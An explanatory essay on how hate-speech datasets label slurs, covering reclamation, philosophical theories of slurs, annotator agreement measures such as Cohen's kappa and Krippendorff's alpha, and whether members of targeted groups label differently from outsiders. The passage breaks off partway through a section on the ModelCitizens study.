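# Who decides whether a slur is derogatory: labels from the targeted group, how many are enough, and what to do when members disagree

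## Slurs, reclaimed uses and how harm labels are made

A slur is a word that people conventionally use to disparage others for belonging to a social group, such as a race, a gender or a sexual orientation. Members of the group sometimes use the word among themselves to express pride or camaraderie, which linguists call reclamation. The difference matters to social media platforms, which rely on software to find hateful posts because their staff cannot read everything. Engineers train or test that software on posts that human readers have labelled as harmful or harmless. Many researchers think those readers should come from the group the slur targets. Nobody has settled how many of them to ask, what share must agree, or what to do when they disagree.

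In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) built a dataset from tweets by non-binary users, replacing the slur in each tweet with a slot that any of several slurs could fill. With the f-word in the slot, one tweet reads "intergenerational [f-word] friendships are soooo important". If a gay man wrote it, it is a warm remark about friendships between older and younger gay men, and the slur is a name the group uses for itself. If a straight man wrote it, he has applied a term of contempt to other people's friendships, and "soooo" starts to sound like mockery. Some posts show that the writer belongs to the group, as "us" does in another tweet containing the words "some of us are actually really dumb", but this one does not. Dorn and colleagues therefore had annotators, who read and label the posts, judge each one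 twice, once supposing that a member of the targeted group had written it and once supposing that an outsider had.

In *Contested Slurs*, the philosopher Bolinger reports a broad consensus that slurs, as words, designate a group of people and derogate them as members of that group. A speaker cannot cancel the derogation just by feeling no contempt. Bolinger imagines an elderly neighbour who recommends hiring workers of Asian descent and praises their work ethic, but refers to them with words that have since become slurs. The words are not harmless just because she sincerely means nothing rude. A hearer's offence does not settle the matter either, since a person who took offence at "refrigerator" would not turn it into a slur. Whether a word is a slur depends on the practice of a community of speakers at a given time, so a word can become a slur and later stop being one. Bolinger sets aside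 uses by members of the targeted group as more complicated, and those are the uses that give dataset builders trouble.

A derogatory use of a word disparages the person or group the word refers to. A reclaimed use, normally by a member of that group, expresses pride or camaraderie instead of contempt. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) follows the philosopher Robin Jeshion in distinguishing pride reclamation from insular reclamation. In pride reclamation, the speaker takes pride in belonging to the group and presents the word as an acceptable name for it, as with "queer". In insular reclamation, members use the word for fellowship with one another but still treat it as an unacceptable name for the group, as with the n-word.

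Many uses of slurs are neither derogatory nor reclaimed. *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage* (Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths, 2020) sorted 39,811 Reddit comments that contained a slur or a word spelled like one. About 52% were derogatory and only 1.4% were reclaimed. About 42% quoted the slur, recalled being called it, or asked other people to stop using it. The remaining 5% contained homonyms, mostly an abbreviation for a car's transmission that is also a slur for transgender people.

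It is usually clear who is a member of the group a slur targets and who is an outsider, but researchers and annotators can disagree. Dorn and colleagues define members as the people the slur's neutral equivalent would name, so for a slur aimed at lesbians, the members are lesbians and everyone else is an outsider. Researchers who recruit annotators usually define the group more broadly. Chance and colleagues invited LGBTQIA+ people in general to judge the f-word, but one trans annotator told them in an interview that cisgender gay men had reclaimed the word, and that a trans person using it would therefore be an outsider.

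### Derogatory, offensive, harmful, reportable

An annotator can answer at least four different questions about a slur in a post, and dataset builders often treat the answers as interchangeable. The word lists that platforms use for moderation are similarly imprecise. *Revisiting Queer Minorities in Lexicons* (Ramesh, Kumar and KhudaBukhsh, 2022) examined twelve such lists in English and found that the sources of some used "profane", "abusive" and "offensive" as synonyms.

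Whether a use is derogatory depends on what the writer expresses. Chance and colleagues gave their annotators a dictionary definition of "derogatory" (expressing a low opinion, disparaging) and warned them that it is not a synonym for "offensive" or "harmful". Under their instructions, even mock rudeness between friends can count as derogatory. Their example is a post that calls rival concert-goers the f-word, complains about how fast they bought up the tickets, and adds "may you perish". A member of the targeted group could easily have written this post, and it would still be derogatory.

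Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that only the individual annotator knows how offended he or she is, whereas hate speech depends on stereotypes that a whole society shares. They cite the United Nations' definition of hate speech as communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. On this view, a sexist remark is sexist however much it offends a particular reader. They advise labelling offence and hate speech separately. If they are right, individual disagreement about hate speech mostly reflects missing experience or varying offence. Chance and colleagues instead regard disagreement among a community's members as real information about how the community understands a word.

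"Harmful" has no settled meaning, so researchers have to define it. Dorn and colleagues listed nine things that make a post harmful if an outsider does them, such as using a slur pejoratively, and only two that make it harmful whoever the author is: causing someone reasonable fear of personal injury, and defending an oppressive system such as sexism. Read literally, these instructions don't count a group member's use of a slur as an insult as harmful unless the post also meets one of the two general conditions. They therefore explain part of any gap in their data between the harm labels for posts by members and posts by outsiders.

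Whether a post should be reported is a question about what a platform should do. Chance and colleagues asked annotators if they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech. Like Dorn and colleagues, they asked this once as if the author belonged to the group and once as if the author were an outsider. They kept this question separate from the others because people who agree about what a writer meant may still disagree about when a model should report the post.

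Merging these labels caused a problem in a later use of the same data. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) needed to split posts into reclaimed and derogatory uses to test moderation software. They used the question about reclamation, which offered "pride", "insular" and "neither", combining the first two as reclaimed and treating "neither" as derogatory or hateful. But "neither" is also the natural answer for a quotation, a memory of abuse or a plea to drop the word, the sort of comment that made up 42% of what Kurrek and colleagues collected. Software that correctly recognised such a post as harmless would be marked wrong. The original dataset has a separate question on whether the use is derogatory, which would have been a safer source for the split.

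### From posts to a gold label

Researchers building a harm dataset usually search for texts by keyword, because slurs are rare in a random sample of posts. Kurrek and colleagues extracted 2.6 million Reddit comments containing one of three slurs, written between 2007 and 2019. They dropped comments by bots and by users with no history, the shortest and longest quarters of the rest, and anything not in English. They then deliberately chose some forums that supported the targeted group, some that were hostile to it and some that were general, because a proportional sample would have contained very few reclaimed uses. Of the 40,000 comments left, only 553 were reclaimed uses. Keyword lists also introduce errors. Ramesh and colleagues found "gay" and "queer" among the most frequent queer-related entries in their twelve lists, alongside outright slurs, and four of the lists came with no explanation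 of how the words were chosen.

Kurrek and colleagues trained their annotators over two days, with group exercises and then two rounds of 200 practice comments, each round followed by a discussion meant to produce a common understanding. Chance and colleagues gave no training and told annotators to answer from their own lived experience, not as representatives of a community. Discussions like those Kurrek and colleagues held probably raise agreement, partly by teaching people to put their own reactions aside, so the two projects' agreement figures do not measure quite the same thing.

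Recruitment determines whose judgement goes into the labels. Kurrek and colleagues chose 20 annotators from 412 applicants, aiming for a spread of sexuality, ethnicity and gender, and paired those who differed as much as possible. This brings in many points of view, but it does not ensure that a Black annotator reads any given comment containing the n-word. The project's ethics approval also did not cover comparing labels with annotators' demographics. Dorn and colleagues and Chance and colleagues recruited only members of the targeted groups. Both teams found them through networks such as Queer in AI, whose participants know far more about machine learning than most members of those groups, so Chance and colleagues do not claim that their findings generalise.

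Several people then label each text, or item, though the number can be small. Kurrek and colleagues collected two labels per comment, and Dorn and colleagues collected two for each combination of post and slur. Chance and colleagues had six members label every post containing the n-word or the f-word, and nine label every post containing the b-word.

Most datasets then reduce these answers to a gold label, the single answer recorded as correct. Kurrek and colleagues kept the label when a pair of annotators agreed and labelled the disputed comments themselves. Chance and colleagues published every annotator's answers without a gold label. To get a yes-or-no answer from those data, Chance and Chang had to choose a threshold, the share of annotators who must give an answer for it to count, though they also kept a graded version. Other dataset builders take a majority vote or store a soft label,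 which records the full spread of answers.

The last step is to train a classifier, a program that assigns labels to new posts, or to test an existing one. Testing is becoming the more important use of the labels. Google's Perspective API, which supplied platforms with toxicity scores for years, is being phased out, and as Chance and Chang describe, platforms are turning to large language models that apply a written policy to each post. A platform can set up such a model without labelled examples of slurs, but it still needs them to check whether the model classifies slurs correctly.

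Bad gold labels lead to two kinds of error. If annotators have marked reclaimed posts as harmful, a classifier trained on their labels will remove group members' speech, and a test built on the same labels will count the removals as correct. Dorn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a toxicity classifier rated tweets by contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. If annotators have marked derogatory posts as harmless, the classifier will leave abuse up, and the test will count that as correct too. A builder can always reduce one error by accepting more of the other, for instance by changing the classifier's threshold, and this choice affects which people bear the mistakes.

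### Measuring agreement

Before trusting a set of labels, researchers check how far the annotators agree. Raw agreement is the share of items that two annotators label the same way. It flatters them, because two people who labelled posts by tossing coins would still match about half the time. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The most common one for two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, gives as:

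kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and a negative value means less than chance.

Suppose two annotators each label 100 posts. The counts below come from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014), with posts in place of the paper's unnamed units.

| | B: harmful | B: not harmful | Total |
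|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| A: not harmful | 6 | 45 | 51 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The annotators gave the same label to 40 + 45 = 85 posts, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is how often they would agree if each used the labels at the same rates but assigned them at random. Annotator A labels 49% of posts "harmful" and B labels 46%, so both would choose "harmful" on 0.49 × 0.46 = 0.225 of the posts. Both would choose "not harmful" on 0.51 × 0.54 = 0.275. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.50. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

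Now take 100 posts that both annotators find almost entirely harmless, again with counts from Shankar and Bangdiwala.

| | B: harmful | B: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| A: not harmful | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Observed agreement has risen to 0.90. But two annotators who each label 95% of posts "not harmful" would by chance both choose that label on 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the posts, and both choose "harmful" on another 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Chance agreement is therefore 0.905, slightly higher than observed agreement, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05.

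Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this effect in 1990, and it still appears in new datasets. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a collection of medical questions and answers in Bangla, two raters agreed on 90.4% of the pairs they checked but had a kappa of −0.011, because each rater gave 95% of the pairs the same label. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) isolated the cause using two vets' examinations of the left eyes of 60 dogs. The vets agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but nearly every eye had passed, and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the table so that passes and failures were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

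Kappa for harm labels therefore depends partly on how the builders collected their posts. A dataset drawn from hostile forums may be mostly harmful and one drawn from members' own accounts mostly harmless, and a low kappa in either could reflect the lopsided mix as much as disagreement between annotators. Other coefficients are less sensitive to the mix. One of them, AC1, is 0.89 for the second table above, but it isn't enough on its own because it doesn't show agreement on each label. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested calculating that separately, by doubling the number of items on which both annotators used the label and dividing by the total number of times either of them used it. In the second table this gives 180/190, or 0.95, for "not harmful" and 0/10 for "harmful". The annotators never agreed that a post was harmful, so the kappa near zero was a reason for concern if the dataset is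 meant for finding harmful posts.

Kappa in its basic form handles only two annotators, both of whom must label everything. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of them and tolerates gaps. It works with disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For yes-or-no labels, observed disagreement is the share of pairs of labels on the same post that differ. If four of six annotators call a post harmful, 4 × 2 = 8 of the 15 pairs disagree, so that post contributes 8/15. When every post has the same number of labels, the average over all posts is the observed disagreement. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all annotators' labels differ. In the first table, there are 95 "harmful" and 105 "not harmful" labels, so expected disagreement is 0.501 and alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.501 = 0.70. In the second, expected disagreement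 is only 0.095 and alpha is −0.05. Alpha and kappa are nearly equal here because the two annotators use each label at similar rates. They differ more when one annotator says "harmful" much more often than the other, since kappa uses each annotator's own label rates to calculate expected disagreement and alpha uses the pooled rates. For the same observed disagreement, both coefficients are lower when one label is much more common than the other.

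Alpha's tolerance for missing answers is useful with slurs. Chance and colleagues, who report alpha, found that annotators of the b-word left nearly 12% of the required answers blank. Some posts were about an actual dog, and one annotator did not feel entitled to judge posts that also contained slurs for groups they did not belong to.

Chance and colleagues treat an alpha of 0.80 as high, but James notes that researchers do not agree on cut-offs. He adds that a low score can come from vague instructions and poor training as well as from real disagreement about the question. A high score does not guarantee that the labels are correct, because ten outsiders who all misread the post about friendships would agree perfectly.

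A builder needs a rule to turn a set of answers into a gold label, because no coefficient can do it, and Dorn and colleagues point out that no such rule exists. They hold that whether a use of a slur is derogatory depends on how members of the targeted group characterise it. Drawing on the philosophers Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore, they leave open how many members have to call a use harmful before it counts as such, and what share of those asked have to agree. These are separate questions, but the number of people asked limits which shares are possible. With two annotators per item, as in their own dataset, the share who say "harmful" can only be none, half or all, so a rule that requires two-thirds is the same as a rule that requires both.

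## Why the targeted group should decide, and the objections

Dorn and colleagues support their case for members' labels with prohibitionism, a theory on which slurs offend because they are forbidden, not because of what they mean. Anderson and Lepore set out the theory in *Slurring Words* (2011), then named it and defended it against objections in *What Did You Call Me?* (2013). If members of the targeted group do the forbidding, dataset builders who ask them whether a word is a slur are asking the people who decide.

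### Slurs as prohibited words

Most philosophers assume that a slur offends by conveying something bad about the group it names. Anderson and Lepore test this by comparing slurs with the familiar ways words convey things. Their examples contain real slurs, but the tests work equally well with "mudblood", the Harry Potter novels' insult for a wizard born to non-wizard parents, which Lepore (2024) uses in *Inflammatory Language*.

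"Hermione is not a mudblood" is as offensive as "Hermione is a mudblood". If the slur asserted something contemptuous about her, denying the sentence should remove the contempt, just as "Hermione is not French" removes any suggestion that she is French. The contempt also behaves differently from an assumption that a sentence takes for granted, as "John has stopped smoking" takes for granted that he used to smoke. A speaker can report such an assumption without sharing it, as in "Mary said that John stopped smoking, but he never smoked". But someone who says "Draco said that Hermione is a mudblood, but I don't think any less of such wizards" has still said something offensive. That speaker is responsible for the offence, since Draco may have used a polite word.

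Anderson and Lepore argue against explaining slurs by tone, the images and feelings that a word calls up in a particular person's mind. They imagine a man who knows no word for a group except the slur. He thinks well of its members and uses the word only to praise them, but his remarks are still offensive. Conversely, racists attach contempt to neutral terms such as "African-American" without turning them into slurs.

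The kind of meaning that best matches a slur's offence is a conventional implicature, a side comment built into a word's meaning. "British but brave" hints at a contrast between being British and being brave, and the hint remains if a speaker puts "it is false that" or "if" in front. A slur's offence remains in the same way. But if the offence were part of the word's meaning, every use would carry it, and reclaimed uses do not. Slurs also offend in places where meaning normally has no effect. The sentence "'but' means but" draws no contrast, yet the same sentence about a slur can offend people, as can a slur inside quotation marks. Anderson and Lepore point out that newsreaders say "the n-word" even when everyone can tell that they are reporting another person's speech.

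They conclude that a slur doesn't need any special content to offend. People who respect the prohibition on a word take offence when someone breaks it, even in a negation, a report or a quotation, because the prohibition covers every occurrence of the word. Some slurs are worse than others because more people want them to go unused, or want this more strongly, often because of painful memories. A strict enough prohibition even extends to similar-sounding words. In 1999 an official in Washington resigned after an outcry because he had described a budget with an old word for "stingy" that sounds like the n-word but is unrelated to it.

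A word can be prohibited because of its history, its literal meaning or the people who introduced it. African Americans once called themselves "colored" and later rejected the word. Whatever the reason, Anderson and Lepore write, "once relevant individuals declare a word a slur, it becomes one". These individuals are usually members of the targeted group, but not always, since there could be slurs for infants, who cannot declare anything.

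A declaration can also fail. In Anderson and Lepore's account, the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson announced at the 1988 Democratic National Convention that people should stop using the word "black". Many African Americans, who associated the word with the Black Panthers and Black Power, resisted treating it as a slur. In a note prompted by an anonymous referee, Anderson and Lepore compare declaring a word a slur to coining a new usage, which becomes established only if "a sufficient number of people" accept it. They don't say how many that is, and they write "people" where one might expect "members of the group". Their main text reads as if a few authoritative figures were enough, while the note makes the outcome depend on how many others accept the declaration.

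Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, describes the successful campaign against "Negro". Drawing on a *Slate* article, she dates the turning point to a speech by the activist Stokely Carmichael in Mississippi in 1966. *Ebony* magazine switched to "black" at the end of that decade. But in a 1968 *Newsweek* poll, more than two-thirds of black Americans still preferred "Negro", which the Associated Press and the *New York Times* were about to drop, and "black" had majority support only by 1974. Preferring one name is a weaker judgement than calling the other a slur, so the polls do not show when enough people had accepted the prohibition, or whether half was enough.

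Members can use slurs for their own group among themselves. One explanation is that the word has acquired a second, friendly meaning, but Anderson and Lepore ask why outsiders cannot then use that meaning too. They mention a white teacher in Kentucky who received the longest suspension in his school system's history after he tried to show camaraderie with black students by using the "-a" form of the n-word. They suggest that the prohibition on a slur contains an escape clause for members of the targeted group, just as sanctions against a country usually exempt medical supplies. The clause does not cover every use by a member, who can still slur his own group. As reclaimed uses spread, the clause may also widen to admit some outsiders. The white writer Carl Van Vechten used the n-word in letters to his friend Langston Hughes, the black poet. Anderson and Lepore leave open how such clauses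 arise and what keeps them in force.

### From the word to the single use

Anderson and Lepore explain how a word becomes a slur, but an annotator usually starts with a word that everyone agrees is one and has to judge a single use of it. Prohibitionism gives little help with that. Taken strictly, the prohibition covers every occurrence of the word, so an annotator who applied the theory would mark a violation even when an outsider quoted a slur to condemn it. Showing members individual posts would be pointless, because the answer would depend only on the word and who wrote it.

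Annotators have something to judge because the escape clause exempts some uses of a prohibited word. Dorn and colleagues asked annotators to suppose that a member of the group had written a post and then to say whether it was harmful, which amounts to asking whether the clause covers it. Anderson and Lepore's theory supports members' authority over that question only if we also assume that a group that can prohibit a word can say which uses are exempt.

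Valtonen (2025), in *Reclamation and the Epistemic Objectionability of Slurs*, defends something close to this premise. Unlike Anderson and Lepore, he thinks that a reclaimed slur acquires a second, inoffensive meaning. In his view, the targeted group has the authority to decide whether outsiders can use the word with that meaning. He compares reclamation with statements about a person's gender. On one philosophical account, these statements both describe the person and settle how others are to treat them, so making them requires the right kind of authority.

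Even if the group has this authority, someone still has to decide whether a particular post is the kind of use the group permits. The group determines which uses are permitted, as a legislature determines what is illegal, but an annotator judging a post can be wrong, like a juror deciding whether a defendant broke the law. Prohibitionism therefore supports giving members the last word on slurs as words more clearly than on individual posts.

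### Three grounds for asking members

Dataset builders could prefer members of the targeted group as annotators for at least three reasons, which have different consequences for how to count the answers.

One argument for letting the targeted group decide is self-determination. In *The Social Life of Slurs*, Nunberg (2016) traces the current use of the word "slur" to changes in American public life in the 1950s and 1960s. In a large archive of newspapers and magazines, he found the phrase "racial slur" only 17 times before 1960, mostly for slights in general, and 2,015 times in the 1980s, nearly always for particular words. The new usage came with a doctrine that every group has the right to determine what others should call it and, more importantly, what they should not. A slur, in this sense, violates that right. Nunberg describes the history of this doctrine and regards it as the product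 of a particular culture, so a builder who relies on it still has to argue that it is correct.

If the self-determination argument is correct, members' answers have authority in the way votes do. Voters may choose unwisely, but they can't be mistaken about what they voted for. The right to decide belongs to the whole group, however, so one member can't exercise it for everyone, and two annotators who agree don't speak for millions. If members are split, the group has not yet decided. A builder who relies on self-determination therefore needs annotators who can represent the group and a rule for how the group decides.

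Another reason is that members have heard the words from both hostile and friendly speakers, and can notice things that outsiders miss. Feminist philosophers make a more general argument, called standpoint theory, that people in a subordinate social position are better placed to see some facts about it than people above them. Antony describes a neighbour who, telling her and her Jewish husband about a property deal, used "Jew" as a verb for bargaining. The neighbour's face changed as he spoke, and she believes he had never before connected the phrase with Jewish people. Scholars can miss things too. Anderson and Lepore admit that, when thinking alone in a study, they have sometimes persuaded themselves that a use of a slur was harmless. They advise asking how a member of the targeted group would react on overhearing it. Nunberg adds that most scholars of slurs neither use the words nor know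 people who do, so their intuitions are really guesses about how other people talk.

Answers based on experience are fallible evidence. A gay man in his sixties may misread a joke that younger gay men make online. An outsider who has spent years moderating hostile forums may recognise an insult that most members have never met. A builder who relies on experience should therefore ask how reliable each annotator is, and has no reason to exclude well-informed outsiders.

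The third reason is that members bear the harm. *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem* (Jeshion 2025) describes several ways a slur can hurt apart from its meaning. It can bring stereotypes to hearers' minds, and it does more psychological and social damage to groups with a long history of oppression. The impact varies from one utterance to the next. If members should decide because they bear the harm, then each person a post injures counts, even when other members feel nothing. A small minority, perhaps even one person, could be enough to make a post harmful, depending on how serious the injury is.

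Suppose ten members of the targeted group read a post and three call it harmful. If the group decides by majority and these ten can stand for it, self-determination favours treating the post as acceptable. But if the concern is harm to individuals, the harm to those three still counts even though they are outvoted.

If the answers are evidence, the verdict depends on what kind of mistakes members make. If each member is right 80% of the time, whether the post is harmful or not, each "harmful" multiplies the odds that the post is harmful by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "not harmful" divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, three "harmful" answers and seven "not harmful" give odds of 4³/4⁷ = 1/256, so the post is almost certainly harmless. Now suppose the possible insult is an obscure one that each member would miss half the time, but would wrongly see in only 5% of harmless posts. Each "harmful"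 then multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each "not harmful" multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The same ten answers now give odds of about 11 to 1 that the post is harmful. Both calculations assume that members make their mistakes independently.

### Whether the contempt comes before the prohibition

Lepore has since abandoned prohibitionism and objects that it reverses cause and effect, since people make slurs taboo because they are offensive. Many prohibitions create no slurs. Religious tradition forbids speaking the name of God, and people once avoided the devil's name for fear of summoning him, but neither name is a slur. The Russian Empire banned Ukrainian, Polish, Lithuanian and Belarusian in the nineteenth century, but the words of those languages did not become slurs.

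A prohibitionist could rightly answer that priests and governments imposed these bans, whereas the prohibition on a slur normally comes from the people it names. But the prohibitionist must then explain why those people objected to the word, and the obvious explanation is that others were already using it with contempt.

Several rival theories explain why slurs derogate with little or no appeal to prohibition. Nunberg thinks a slur means exactly the same as the neutral word for the group and differs only in who conventionally uses it. A speaker who pointedly chooses the bigots' word over the neutral one associates himself with the bigots. Nunberg writes that "slurs are derogative because they're the words that racists use", and he thinks prohibitions contribute almost nothing. Antony bases her explanation on the word's history. A slur is typically a name that others gave the group while oppressing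 it, and that people who approve of the oppression still use. She credits Anderson and Lepore with convincing her that history matters, but she sees no need to appeal to prohibition. Jeshion thinks slurs are pejorative by linguistic convention. She argues that breaking a taboo causes additional offence to people who care about the taboo, but that this cannot explain why the word derogates anyone.

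The philosopher Christopher Hom's view is even further from prohibitionism. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* describes it, racist institutions determine what a slur means, and the meaning includes both the stereotypes those institutions promote and the mistreatment they prescribe. Speakers can use a slur without knowing all this, just as people who cannot tell an elm from a beech can use both words correctly. Nunberg doubts that speakers assert so much when they use a slur. For example, a man may use a slur for the owners of a Chinese restaurant when he only means to tell his wife that he will get dinner there.

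On all four theories, members discover that a word is a slur rather than making it one by declaring it so. They could therefore be wrong about how bigots talk, where a word came from or what meaning a racist institution has given it. Members are still good witnesses, because bigots aim these words at them. But their say now rests on expertise, which some outsiders also have. A historian, for example, may know a word's origins better than most members do. A builder who rejects prohibitionism can still ask members first, but their answer no longer guarantees that a label is correct.

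But not every disagreement between members would then be a mistake. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, observe that competent speakers routinely disagree about which slur for a group is worst, and that this disagreement doesn't show ignorance of the language on either side.

### Derogation without offence, and offence without derogation

Bolinger's point that a hearer's reaction does not decide whether a word is derogatory is a problem for anyone who counts reactions. Jeshion makes a similar claim about individual uses, arguing that someone who uses a slur as a weapon derogates its target even if nobody takes offence and no harm follows. *No Harm Still Foul* gives the example of bigots who use slurs with each other, which seems wrong even though it is unlikely to have bad effects. Similarly, few members of the targeted group may ever read a comment in the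 hostile forums that Kurrek and colleagues sampled, so a plainly derogatory comment there could hurt none of them. Harm to members can justify a "harmful" label or a decision to report a post, but it cannot be what makes a use derogatory.

Language can also offend without derogating anyone. In 2020 a professor at the University of Southern California, lecturing on filler words in different languages, pronounced a common Mandarin one that sounds like the n-word. He did not mean to provoke anyone, but some students said it had caused them pain. Stojnić and Lepore describe an Australian doughnut advertisement in which two doughnuts replaced the "o" in "congratulations", so that part of the word accidentally spelled a racial slur. The company removed the advertisement and apologised. Stojnić and Lepore conclude that certain sounds and spellings trigger the offence, whether or not anyone has used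 the slur itself.

Antony replies that sounds and spellings have this power only because people recognise a particular word in them, or think they do. Her example is the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who once asked a New York policeman, "Who do you think you are, Kant?" The policeman heard a different word and arrested him. Antony suspects that the policeman might have chuckled if he had understood. Whoever is right, an annotator could truthfully say that the lecture or the advertisement upset them and still deny that either derogated anyone, so a builder who wants to know about derogation should not ask annotators whether they were upset.

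Bolinger shows how members' reactions could matter without any single reaction being decisive. She imagines a botanist who brings peanut brownies to his daughter's daycare and announces that they contain no nuts. He is using the word correctly in its botanical sense, but he should have spoken differently because he could expect the other parents to misunderstand him, with serious results for a child with an allergy. Similarly, Bolinger favours theories on which a term is derogatory if people connected with the speaker generally expect it to be. A speaker may therefore be right to dismiss one hearer's complaint, but not the understanding she can expect across a whole network of speakers.

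Members' views carry extra weight on this account, because an outsider who keeps using a name the group has rejected shows contempt by ignoring the group's wishes. Bolinger suggests that members' stated preference may be enough to oblige outsiders to defer. Self-determination would then still be a moral reason to defer, even if members cannot make a word derogatory by decree. On this account, annotators could also be asked a different question, which is how people would take the post. Their answers are evidence about how a community understands it, and that community may include outsiders. Members are the natural people to ask about a post on a forum for gay men, but their answers might not show how most readers would understand a post addressed to everybody.

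### Outsiders who reclaim slurs

Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022), in *Who Reclaims Slurs?*, present evidence that outsiders also succeed in reclaiming slurs under special circumstances. They regard the usual restriction to members as an approximation that theorists should not build into the definition of reclamation. If they are right, an annotator cannot rule out that a friendly post is a reclaimed use just because an outsider wrote it.

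In *Reclamation*, Popa-Wyatt treats outsiders' successful uses of a slur as extensions of something members started. In her theory, using a slur is a conversational move that gives the target a low-power role and the speaker a dominant one. A member who applies the word to himself makes a new move, open only to members, that gives them a powerful role. She cites experiments by the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues, in which people felt more powerful after labelling themselves with a slur, observers judged them and their group to be more powerful, and the word came to seem less negative. Members sometimes let very close friends join in, but outsiders cannot begin the process on a group's behalf because their use of the word so easily evokes the role of the oppressor. Valtonen agrees that outsiders may join in while the group keeps its authority.

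If so, reclamation by outsiders is compatible with members' authority, but it makes the annotator's task harder. Hughes could tell Van Vechten whether he minded the word, but an annotator who reads one line from a stranger cannot see what the writer's friends have permitted. Telling annotators to suppose that an outsider wrote the post does not give them this information, and the answer may depend on it.

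Members also disagree about whether anyone should reclaim a slur. Popa-Wyatt adopts a distinction between "reclaimers", who want to change what a word does, and "absolutists", who think it will always be hurtful and want to eradicate it. An absolutist can still recognize a friendly use. Anderson and Lepore note that some African Americans vocally oppose every reclaimed use of the n-word. They do not hear it as a slur when other members say it, but they think this use helps spread racist ideas among outsiders. Such a person could consistently call a post harmful but not derogatory. If a builder asks only about harm, a disagreement about whether to reclaim the word will look like a disagreement about what the writer meant.

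### Who speaks for the group

Dataset builders can ask only the members they can reach. Political theorists call it elite capture when a group's better-placed members take over a role or benefit meant for the whole group, and a panel of annotators could be an example. Dorn et al. and Chance et al. found annotators through networks such as Queer in AI, and these annotators may use and hear slurs differently from members with no ties to a university.

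Anderson and Lepore admit that it is "tricky" to say who counts as a relevant individual, and the history of "queer" shows why. Popa-Wyatt describes its public reclamation as a deliberate political act, which the founders of Queer Nation promoted in a flyer at New York's 1990 Pride march. Other LGBT people still reject the word because of its past. Groups also have internal hierarchies. Before decriminalisation, some less conspicuous gay men applied slurs such as the f-word to flamboyant ones, perhaps sometimes with contempt. Both sets of men would have counted as members of the group, but as annotators they might well have given different labels.

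An unrepresentative minority is sometimes right. In 1966 most black Americans disagreed with Carmichael about "Negro", but within a decade most of them agreed with him. Jackson was probably better known than Carmichael had been, but his campaign against "black" failed. In both cases, a builder could not have predicted from the speaker's prominence whether the group would follow.

The danger of elite capture is a reason to recruit members more widely, not to stop asking them, because the usual alternative, a panel of outsiders, represents the group even less well. The damage a narrow panel does depends on why the builder wanted members. If the reason was self-determination, the damage is severe, because nobody authorised those people to decide for the rest, and adding another hundred from the same network would not help. If the reason was experience, annotators need to be well informed but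 not typical. However, people from one network are likely to miss the same things, so ten of their answers carry less information than ten independent ones. If the reason was harm, the builder should worry most about who is absent. The members who suffer the most abuse may be the least willing to spend hours reading slurs for a research project, and a dataset made without them will undercount the injuries the posts cause.

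## Whether members label differently from outsiders

Finding members of a targeted group who will label slurs takes effort. Chance and colleagues kept their sign-up survey open from October 2024 to April 2025, and only 21 of the 54 people who answered it finished the task. This effort is less worthwhile if outsiders would give the same labels, so several research teams have shown the same posts to members and outsiders. The two groups usually differ on average, but the gaps are often small, and people within each group disagree with one another nearly as much as they disagree with the other group.

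### ModelCitizens

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, recruited 828 people in the United States to rate posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. For each post, three members of the group it concerned and three outsiders rated how "toxic, offensive or harmful" it was to that group on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores above 3 counted as toxic.

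The posts came from Toxigen, an earlier collection of machine-written statements about minorities. Suvarna and colleagues chose 2,520 statements, balanced between those scored as toxic in Toxigen and the rest. One reads "lesbian is a sexual identity, not a sexual behavior". They then used the language model GPT-4o to write two Reddit-style conversations around each statement, one hostile and one not. Members rated how realistic these conversations were, and the 4,302 that passed brought the total to 6,822 items.

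Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the items, and outsiders were more often harsher. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members did to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, and they often saw harm to Jewish people where Jewish annotators saw none. But they tended to miss harm that Asian annotators saw in posts about Asian people. For the other three groups, the two kinds of disagreement were more evenly balanced.

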